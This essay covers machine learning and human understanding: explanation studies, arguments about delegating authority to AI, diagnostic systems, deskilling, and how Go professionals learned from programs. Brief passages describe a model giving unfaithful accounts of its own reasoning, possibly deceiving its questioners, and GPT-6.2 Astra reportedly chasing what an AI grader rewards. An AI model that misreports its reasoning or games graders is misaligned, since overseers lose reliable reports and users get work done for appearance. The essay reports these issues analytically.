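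Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They used inductive logic programming, in which a program looks for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. They asked 43 cognitive science students to imagine working in a chemical laboratory. The students saw a list of 21 reactions, each turning one substance into another, and ten test results, each showing whether a pair of substances was "exothermic". Under the hidden rule, a pair was exothermic if a chain of two reactions led from the first substance to the second. For example, substance ac turns into ag, and ag turns into an, so the pair (ac, an) is exothermic.

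Of the 22 students who tried to find the rule, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test questions. After they had seen the machine's four-line rule, they averaged 5.24. Some of the gain could have come from practice, but probably not most of it, because the 21 students who saw the rule without having to look for it first averaged 4.33. (The 1.76 leaves out the student who found the rule and got full marks. Including that student would raise it to about 2.0.)

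The rule was the definition of a grandparent, with substances in place of people and two kinds of reaction in place of mothers and fathers, so the machine hadn't found anything new to humanity. The students had also studied Prolog, the programming language in which the rules appeared. Still, the experiment shows that a rule can be very hard to find but easy to use once somebody points it out.

Using a rule isn't quite the same as grasping it, but a related experiment by Muggleton and colleagues suggests that people who grasp a rule tend to use it better. They showed 78 students short programs with meaningless names and asked what each one meant. On the program for "ancestor", the 32 students who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. However, the students who named it correctly may simply have been better at logic.

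### When explanations make people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that a correct explanation can do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands, so that people couldn't use what they already knew, and had a program learn how to win. The program's rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of your marks in a line whose third space is free. The rule works because your opponent can block only one pair at a time.

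The researchers analysed 58 people whose first scores were middling. All of them were shown the correct moves as they practised, and half also saw the program's rules explained in words and pictures. The explanations made no clear difference in positions that could be won in one move. In positions that took two moves to win, people who saw the explanations did better than the others (p = 0.028, where p is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the explanations had no effect). In positions that took three, the scores of people who saw the explanations fell after the training (p = 0.005). The evidence for the benefit is fairly weak, given that the study compared three kinds of position, but the evidence for the harm is stronger. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect.

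Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and using it takes less effort than working out the answer directly. Winning in one move is so easy that a rule saves no effort. The full rule for winning in three moves has seven parts. Judging by what people wrote afterwards, the online players could describe about two of them and a small group of students about four. The people who saw that rule apparently learned part of it and applied that part as if it were the whole rule.

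One way to help human understanding keep up is to teach in smaller steps. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) had people use a balance to put fruit in order of weight. Among the 79 people whose results they analysed, those who first learned to merge two ordered rows, a useful step in sorting a longer one, sorted better than those who learned to sort first (p = 0.001). Adding explanations based on the machine's rules had no significant effect on scores.

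For the island game and the sorting task, researchers had to write templates by hand to turn the machine's rules into explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models instead. The task was to find a single fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, while one that splits them one and seven usually leaves seven and leaves 6.25 on average.

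The researchers analysed results from 144 people, who learned from examples alone, examples with explanations written by language models, or examples with short explanations written by experts. They then tested everyone on circuits and on two similar problems, a blocked water system and a search through an ordered list. Average scores didn't differ significantly between the three groups on any of these tests. Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

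The language models that graded the explanations rated the long, well-organised ones written by language models above the terse templates of earlier experiments, but people learned no more from the long ones than from the examples alone. Models from early 2025 wrote these explanations, and today's models may well write better ones. But a developer who uses one model to grade another's teaching could still reward explanations that don't help people learn.

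### Language models as tutors

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should actively teach people how the models work and what they have learned. Over a long conversation, the model would track what the person understands and use that to decide what to explain next, as a good tutor does and a written explanation can't. The person would gradually come to understand the model better.

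One proposal draws on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can manage alone. In its chess example, a language model notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. The model then introduces a concept that no human player has, invents a name for it and sets puzzles that build up to it. Another study has already taught grandmasters ideas from the chess program AlphaZero, though without this kind of conversation between player and model.

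A tutor might deal with the cognitive window by breaking a seven-part rule into pieces and checking each one with the student before going on. But Kim and colleagues describe a research programme and report no trial. They also admit that the method would be hard to evaluate, because the student's replies are part of it and no two conversations would be alike.

A more serious difficulty is that the tutor's account of itself may be wrong. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a language model can give a fluent account of its reasoning that doesn't match the computation behind its answer. This matters less in chess, where the player can test the advice by playing, than when the lesson is about the model itself. Kim and colleagues accept that their method may not suit a model that tries to deceive. They suggest questioning such a model while researchers alter its internal workings,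 to see whether its story stays consistent. Researchers would already need to understand the model's internals fairly well to do this, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls translating a model's internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck.

### In principle and in time

None of this settles whether people will learn quickly enough. Suppose again that the number of results worth understanding doubles every year, while the number of specialists stays the same. If better teaching made every result ten times quicker to learn, the specialists could keep up for another 3.3 years, since 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. After that, teaching would have to become twice as fast every year. After ten years, a result that once took a working month of 160 hours to learn would have to take about nine minutes.

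One reply is that nobody needs to learn everything. No mathematician today knows all of mathematics, and people don't usually conclude that mathematics has outrun human understanding. In Dennett's view, it is enough that somebody understands each important result and can explain it to others. That standard is much easier to meet. But someone still has to decide which results are important, and if there are enough results, people may hand that job to a machine too.

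Kim and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that human understanding risks being outpaced without major breakthroughs. They said people should make use of the period in which models mostly cooperate and mostly know things that people also know. For decades, researchers designed simple, readable models for people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) instead describes ones that AI agents design for language models to read, so a model can count as readable even if no person has read it.

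Shalyt and colleagues think physics still needs explicit theories. They do suggest, as a provocation, that some AI discoveries may depend on new kinds of mathematics that machines can pass to one another but can't explain to us, in which case "attempts at human understanding might just slow down progress". In support of explicit theories, they point out that deep advances have often begun where data were scarce or misunderstood, and a program trained on large amounts of data has the least to work with there. An explicit theory also contains claims that can turn out to be false, while a model that only predicts can always be retrained.

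If one machine can build directly on another's result, waiting for people to understand that result delays the work. But if the next step is to see that everyone has been asking the wrong question, as has sometimes happened in physics, the time spent understanding the last result may make that step possible. Shalyt and colleagues think the ability to recognize a wrong question is what AI systems still lack. If AI systems acquire it, the scientific case for waiting will be much weaker.

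## The case for keeping human judgment in charge

Even if people can learn whatever machines discover, they still have to decide how much authority to give them. Dennett was hopeful about what people could understand together, but much less hopeful about how much authority they would hand to machines. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) argued that the fear of superintelligent machines taking over distracts people from a nearer problem. He wrote that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

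### Two conditions for handing over decisions

In Dennett's account, people give up control without ever deciding to, because each step makes sense by itself. They use calculators for long sums because calculators are faster and almost never wrong, and they rely on phones instead of maps because phones keep better track of where they are. Medicine is a later step, and Dennett thought that if a machine diagnoses illness better than doctors do, doctors have a moral duty to use it, and one who defies it invites a malpractice suit. Book Summaries reports that his 2017 book compares such a doctor to someone who sets out across the Atlantic without GPS.

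He saw nothing wrong with handing the drudgery of thought to machines, as long as people didn't delude themselves about what the machines understood and they kept up their own skills.

People easily delude themselves. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a simple program that turned a person's statements back into questions, and was dismayed at how readily people believed they were having a serious conversation with it. Dennett expected this tendency to lead people to ask more of machines than their designers intended, and to trust the results.

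Maintaining human skills matters most when machines stop working. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, asks what would happen if a solar storm destroyed the world's electronics. A tractor replaces a farmer's muscles, but the farmer still knows how to plough. If software replaces that knowledge too, there may be nobody left who can do the work when the software fails.

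A doctor who dutifully follows the better machine gets little practice at diagnosing without it, a problem Dennett never fully resolved. His partial answer was to build a different kind of tool. He contrasted a bulldozer, which moves earth but leaves its driver as weak as before, with a Nautilus exercise machine, which makes its user stronger. He thought most AI was like the bulldozer, and wanted more software that teaches people a principle until they no longer need it.

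### Licences, penalties and strict liability

Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, proposed licensing the people who operate powerful AI systems, as governments already license pharmacists and crane operators. The exam would reverse the Turing test by testing the human judge, who would have to find the machine's weaknesses to get a licence. Manufacturers would have to publish the kinds of question their system can't responsibly answer, much as drug companies list side effects, and would pay heavy penalties for flaws they "overlooked".

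Maden quotes a harsher passage from the book, in which Dennett wants to jail people who deliberately make their systems hide gaps and pass for human. Dennett also wants the public to ridicule the cute voices and canned small talk that make a program seem to understand more than it does.

Another remedy in the book is strict liability for people who use AI to make decisions. They would have to pay for any harm that resulted, however careful they had been, whereas the ordinary law of negligence requires a victim to show that somebody was careless. Suppose a firm uses a system for 10,000 decisions a year, and one in a thousand does $50,000 of damage. The firm should expect to pay $500,000 a year. If half of those errors come from a weakness the supplier knows about, the supplier could save the firm up to $250,000 a year by telling it which cases to keep away from the system. The firm and its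 insurer would then prefer suppliers who admit what their products can't do.

### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had a more general reason for withholding authority from AI systems. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), a tribute by an AI researcher who knew him for thirty years, explains the distinction between reckoning and judgment at the centre of his 2019 book. Reckoning is skill at calculation, which AI systems have in abundance. Judgment is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". It requires a thinker to distinguish the world from their own picture of it, and to care when the two differ.

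A navigation program may direct a driver onto a bridge that collapsed last night. The driver brakes because she cares about the river, not the map. The program could receive an update about the bridge, but in Smith's view it would have nothing at stake with or without the update.

He was terrified that people might rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment, and that they might be so impressed by reckoning that they stop expecting anything else of one another. A court system that rated its judges by how often they agreed with a computer's risk score would be making the second mistake.

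Smith gives no test for which tasks need judgment, so this argument is hard to turn into a rule for deciding what to delegate. People once saw great feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, then called arithmetic mindless after machines learned to do it. The meaning of "judgment" could narrow in the same way, until it covers only what machines can't yet do. Smith did say that people should use a reckoning system only if they are ready to take responsibility for its data, its categories and every step of its inferences. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly every large neural network, because nobody can follow the steps.

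People also fall short of Smith's standard. A tired or prejudiced judge may not use their capacity for judgment. Someone who cares only about results could add that if a machine's calculations save more patients, the fact that it doesn't care about them is a poor reason to prefer a caring doctor who gets the diagnosis wrong. This objection seems right for any task where we can count the results and agree on what to count, but it has less force where people disagree about what a good result would be.

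### Correlations and causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, raised a more technical doubt about machine learning. *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie, describes three levels of reasoning as rungs on a ladder. On the lowest rung, a person can see which things tend to occur together. On the middle rung, they can predict what will happen if they change something. On the top rung, they can work out what would have happened if they had acted differently. Pearl held that the machine learning of the time was stuck on the lowest rung, and told *Quanta Magazine* that its achievements amounted to "just curve fitting".

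An invented set of hospital records shows the difficulty. Of 1,000 patients, 500 took a drug and 500 did not:

| | Took the drug | Died | Did not take it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe illness | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

A program that only looks for correlations will learn that patients who took the drug died almost twice as often. That is a perfectly good prediction about the next patient whose record mentions the drug. But suppose that doctors mostly gave the drug to people who were already severely ill. Then we should compare like with like, and the drug helps in both groups. To estimate what would happen if everyone took it, Pearl averages the two death rates according to how common each group is:

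P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

The "do" marks an action rather than an observation. The same sum for giving nobody the drug comes to 30%, so the drug saves lives.

Suppose instead that all the patients began with the same illness, that chance determined who took the drug, and that the drug itself often made the illness severe. Then the bottom row gives the right comparison, and the drug kills people. The numbers in the table are the same in both stories, so the records alone can't show which is true, and adding a million more patients wouldn't help. Somebody has to know how the illness and the treatment came about, or run an experiment.

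The mathematics is sound, but it limits only systems that learn from passive records alone. A program that learns by acting observes the effects of its actions, which puts it on the middle rung. Language models are harder to classify because they train on text, much of it by people who ran experiments and wrote down what caused what.

### What AI had overtaken by 2026

Dennett wrote in 2019 that AI systems were not agents, and that they still lacked the strategies and the capacity for self-criticism and innovation needed to go beyond their data. He thought turning Watson, IBM's quiz-show champion, into a rounded conversational agent would be like turning a pocket calculator into Watson. AI systems now routinely converse fluently, and the rest of his claim has not held up either.

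Some of the clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, which it achieved by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

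This counts against several of the camp's predictions. According to Book Summaries, Dennett's book describes systems like AlphaGo as blind to kinds of events outside their training. Pearl's complaint about curve fitting doesn't apply to a system that tries something, sees what changes and infers a rule. Mitchell still maintains that AI lacks a "world model", an internal picture of how things work that lets people cope with new situations, but GPT-6 Astra evidently builds one, at least for games.

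Dennett also made the opposite mistake of expecting too much of a machine, despite his own warnings against doing so. He suggested that medical diagnosis might prove to be the best use of Watson's technology, but IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022 after years of disappointing results.

Part of the argument still holds because it never depended on machines being stupid. Even a very capable system can be given more authority than its competence justifies if that competence is uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better than its predecessors at handling ambiguous instructions, and says that it waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got a worse reception. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges it to have very high intelligence but very low wisdom. He finds that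 it solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted, and that it tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward.

That is one reviewer's verdict, though he says most of the feedback has been negative too. It looks a lot like reckoning without judgment. It doesn't confirm Smith's explanation, however, since better training might cure the fault without giving the model anything to care about. (Dennett's confidence that takeover was a distraction is harder to share now that developers treat loss of control over capable systems as a practical problem.)

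### Doctors against a diagnostic system

It is only fair to examine human judgment as well as the machines. If it is to stay in charge, it should be good at something, and medicine is the field where Dennett expected it to lose to machines.

On October 22, 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. It uses several AI agents to imitate a panel of physicians. The panel starts from a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the main results:

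| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that, in an earlier version of the study, Microsoft had kept the physicians from using textbooks or consulting colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The new study addressed part of this objection by letting physicians use reference materials. That raised their score on the very hard cases from 22% to 36%, but most of the gap remained.

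Other limits matter more. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole teams usually handle such cases, and Microsoft didn't compare the system with either. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that the consultations were simulated and conducted in writing. If a patient's file lacked a test result, the software could make up a plausible one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the official diagnosis in 13 of them. If the other records contain mistakes at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on some cases.

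Nobody has yet shown that patients do better with the system, either. Microsoft plans to test it at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use it alongside their normal care.

The imitation panel is the less important part of the system. UA.News reports that on the very hard cases, the language model GPT-5 scored 78.9% by itself with a short prompt. Adding the panel raised the score by only about four points, though it also cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 a case to about $5,400. On the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. Most of the diagnostic skill came from general training, which is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson.

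These results support Dennett's claim about duty more than his warning about clueless machines. A generalist with a baffling case and no specialist to call should consult such a system. It is less clear whether they should also be free to overrule it.

### When people can overrule the machine

The usual compromise is to let the machine advise and a person decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how well this works by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

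In one of the experiments, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but people with the AI's help managed only 69%. In another, which used photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Across the experiments, pairing people with AI tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when they were worse.

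To improve on a machine's answers, a person needs some knowledge of when the machine fails. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a machine is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 38% of questions, and the machine will be right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, or about 63%. If the person settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair would be right 75% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. If the person could always tell who was right, the pair would reach 94%. To do better than the machine alone, the person has to side with the right party in more than 63% of disagreements.

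The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled mostly predate today's language models, but giving doctors a better model didn't remove the problem. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference materials. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points above the second group, but the physicians who could consult it made little use of its advice.

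The gap is even wider in Microsoft's study. If the system's mistakes on the very hard cases were unrelated to the physicians' mistakes, the system would be right in nine out of ten cases where only one of them had the correct diagnosis. Putting a person in charge of every decision therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and it can lead to more deaths where the machine is much better.

### Judging research proposals

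Human judgment does better than AI where nobody can look up the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The best model, Fable 5, picked the proposal the experts preferred in 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

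The 77% depends heavily on how the 92 pairs of proposals were chosen. When researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Each researcher then discussed the disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. After this, the judgments they called strongly confident matched those of a different pair of researchers, who had held their own discussion, 68% of the time. Keeping only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart raised agreement further. So the 77% describes experts at their best, judging clear cases after someone had challenged them. A quick verdict from an expert who reads a proposal alone is much less reliable.

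The test also measures agreement with experts, who can all agree and still be wrong. Someone would have to carry out the research to find out whether they were right.

With only 92 pairs, the models' scores have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is uncertain. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one fits the question. They think future models could close the gap.

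But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. There were too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but there is no sign here that research judgment automatically improves as models get better at other things.

AI models can be very good at safety research when they can measure their progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, for which public tests already exist. The agents' best methods reduced all ten significantly. But somebody had already decided those faults were worth fixing and worked out how to measure them.

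### Skills that fade

People can only contribute judgment if they still have it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for skill loss at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The clinics still did some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work before and after AI was introduced.

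In the three months before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

The study doesn't prove Dennett's "use it or lose it", because it wasn't a randomised trial and something else may have changed. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had it. If lost skill were the only change, we would expect the AI to make up for it. Skill loss within three months is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

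An experiment on students gives firmer evidence about learning a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48% better in practice, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A second version gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had no chatbot. The two versions illustrate Dennett's bulldozer and Nautilus machine well, although the Nautilus version only avoided the harm and didn't improve students' exam results.

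In NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, the philosopher Alva Noë replies to Dennett that people have always depended on technology. Few of us could make a fire without matches, and losing a skill to a tool in this way is often worthwhile. But Noë grants that today's networks make the risk different, because a failure could take away at the same time both the tools and the stored knowledge of how to manage without them. This suggests protecting the skills people need to tell that a system is failing and to manage without it, and letting many of the others go.

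### Goals, limits and responsibility

A surgeon's software might estimate that an operation adds two years of life on average and carries a 5% risk of death during surgery. A patient who wants above all to be at a daughter's wedding next month may refuse the operation, and more data about tumours wouldn't show that the patient is mistaken. Even if the software correctly predicted the refusal, it wouldn't have the right to refuse on the patient's behalf. People can ask a machine to choose their goals for them, as some leave every decision to a trustee, but that is itself a large choice, and they need to be able to reverse it.

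People can also notice when a case lies outside the range in which a machine has proved reliable. They do this better by asking how the new case differs from the old ones than by overruling the machine whenever an answer feels wrong, which tends to go badly. Libnanews reports that Microsoft's emergency cases left out patients who went straight to resuscitation, so a score of 80% is little evidence of how the system would perform on them. A hospital can act on that fact without understanding anything about the network, provided that somebody discloses it, and Dennett wanted the law to require such disclosure. People still need to make this check when a machine's average performance is superhuman, because amateurs have beaten top Go programs by steering them into positions the programs evaluated wrongly.

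Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. Dennett used to challenge his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Such a robot would be hard to punish for breaking its promise, because prison would barely affect it and dismantling it would be little threat if it had a backup. Until there is a penalty that can deter a machine, a person or a company must be responsible for what it does.

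But naming a responsible person can become a way to assign blame. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, warns that a duty to oversee AI may demand more attention than a person can give, making the overseer a "liability sponge" for the system's defects. AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to sue over harm from AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, however, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, which puts the cost on whoever can fix the product. Dennett's version would put it on the user and rely on insurers to pressure the manufacturer. That might work for a hospital but would be hard on a nurse who has ten seconds to accept or reject a recommendation.

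## Go and chess: what people have learned from the machines

Board games are a good place to study what people learn from machines, because players keep records of their games and a program stronger than any person can grade every move. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Touching stones of one colour form a group, which comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it.

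A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 3.9 billion (250⁴) lines of play, compared with 810,000 in chess. Programmers also lacked a formula for judging who was ahead. Counting the pieces is a decent start in chess, but Go players usually have about the same number of stones on the board.

### From human games to self-play

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves were worth examining and how to judge the positions they led to. Silver, Huang and colleagues described its training in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They first trained a network to imitate people, using about 30 million moves by strong players on an internet Go server. In positions from games it hadn't trained on, the network picked the human player's move 57% of the time.

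A program that only imitates people will copy their mistakes too. So the team had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

Then they trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. It learned from 30 million self-play positions, each labelled with the result of its game. The team took only one position from each game. In an earlier attempt they had used many positions from the same games, and because these differed by only a stone or two and shared one result, the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

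To choose a move, AlphaGo used both networks in a search. It repeatedly followed a line of play from the current position, and at each step took the move with the highest score, which was the move's average value from earlier visits plus a bonus. The bonus was large for moves that the imitation network rated as likely, and shrank each time the program visited the move. At the end of the line, AlphaGo averaged the second network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough game played to the finish, and used this average to update every move along the line. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most.

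(Oddly, the original imitation network made better suggestions for this search than its stronger, self-trained copy. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.)

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his time, 4–1.

The next year, DeepMind removed most of what had come from people. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, hand-written descriptions of the position or rough play-outs, and it had one network instead of two. It kept the rules, the search and the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the position. The network started with random weights and learned from its own search. Suppose it rates moves A and B as equally likely, but the search visits A 400 times and B 1,200 times. Training then moves the network's preferences towards 25% for A and 75%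 for B, and its estimate of the winner towards the side that won the game. The better network improves the next search, which the network then learns from.

SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero took three days to overtake the version that had beaten Lee, and just over a month to overtake every other version. After the three days, DeepMind played it against the Lee version, and it won 100 games to none. It learned some things in a strange order. Beginners learn early to read a "ladder", a zigzag chase across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in its training.

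AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the 100–0 score doesn't by itself show that human games hold a program back. DeepMind made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training. Facebook AI (2019) found something similar with its program ELF OpenGo, whose ability to predict professionals' moves stopped improving in the first tenth of its training while its play kept getting stronger. It eventually won 60% of its games against a prototype that had won all 20 games against four top professionals.

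### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game against Lee, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players had long considered this a bad move because it lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line. One English-language commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

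DeepMind's David Silver later checked the program's figures and found that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move. The estimate was based on what AlphaGo had learned about human play, and doesn't measure how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to choose it. About 325 points were still empty, so someone placing a stone at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play there.

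The search could still find the move. Leaving out a constant, AlphaGo's rule for choosing what to examine next was:

score = average value + likelihood × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose a familiar move A has a likelihood of 0.5 and a strange move B has a likelihood of 0.0001. The position is even, so both start with a value of 0, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At first the program visits only A. As it does, A's bonus shrinks and B's slowly grows, and after about 5,000 visits B has the higher score. If the program then visits B and estimates its value at 0.1, it will keep returning to B for as long as the value stays that high.

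DeepMind said that AlphaGo had also given Lee's 78th move in the fourth game a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly and lost the game. So the figure measures how unusual a move is for a person, and people do sometimes find moves that unusual.

Move 37 was also easier to explain than to predict. It gave Lee territory at the side in return for influence over the centre of the board, a trade any strong player can follow once somebody points it out. But learning to find such moves is much harder than understanding one in hindsight, and to see whether people have learned to, we need to look at how they have played since.

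### What professionals absorbed

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared professionals' moves with those of Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's method. For each position, they had the program choose a move, then used it to estimate the player's chance of winning after each choice:

gap = winning chance after the program's move − winning chance after the player's move

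If the program's move would give a player a 54% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 50.5%, the gap is 3.5 percentage points. That was about the average gap in a study of 1.36 million moves that 357 Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020.

The gap barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee. It clearly narrowed after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out and players could use a superhuman program at home. Players who had no access to the programs during their military service didn't improve, which makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues think the timing shows the value of explanations. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, whereas players could use Leela Zero to see how it would respond to any alternative move and how each one would change the chance of winning.

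The essayist Henrik Karlsson is not sure he believes this. The open programs also gave players an unlimited supply of examples, including from their own games, so the players may have picked up patterns without following any reasoning. A commenter on Karlsson's essay thinks both could be true, since looking through a program's replies is concentrated practice at recognising patterns. The Korean data can't separate these explanations, because the replies and the extra examples became available at the same time.

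*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), a later and larger study by Shin and colleagues, covered more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The researchers scored each move as 100 minus the gap, so a move as good as the program's scored 100. They also scored each game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a position not already in their database, so a game whose first new position came at move 7 scored 53. Both quality and novelty rose after superhuman programs arrived, and new moves became more closely associated with good ones. Shin and colleagues concluded that the programs had encouraged players to drop old habits and explore.

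However, the 2023 study looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, and a full game lasts around 240. In the 2020 version, the improvement came almost entirely in the first 50 moves, and none was visible from move 51 to move 140.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale thinks this means that professionals have mostly memorised the programs' favourite openings. Shin and colleagues had argued against this explanation, partly because moves also improved after a game had left known positions. But Go players usually memorise joseki, standard sequences in a single corner, and combine them, rather than memorising whole boards. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's games, the full board was new by move 7, but every move up to move 36 was memorised within its own corner. By this account, a professional makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

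This is a strong objection to the claim about novelty. It is weaker evidence that middlegame play hasn't improved, because the measure has a problem, which tuesdaybornwhale also describes. A mistake worth one point of territory can lower a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points in a close game, but by very little when one side is far ahead. If both players now handle the opening better, they may reach move 60 in a closer game, where each later mistake lowers the chance of winning by more. Players could then make smaller mistakes in the middlegame without their scores improving.

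Some popular accounts claim much more than either study found. Karlsson wrote that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest players before AI. The same commenter objected that the researchers had never claimed an ordinary professional could now beat Lee Sedol or Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017.

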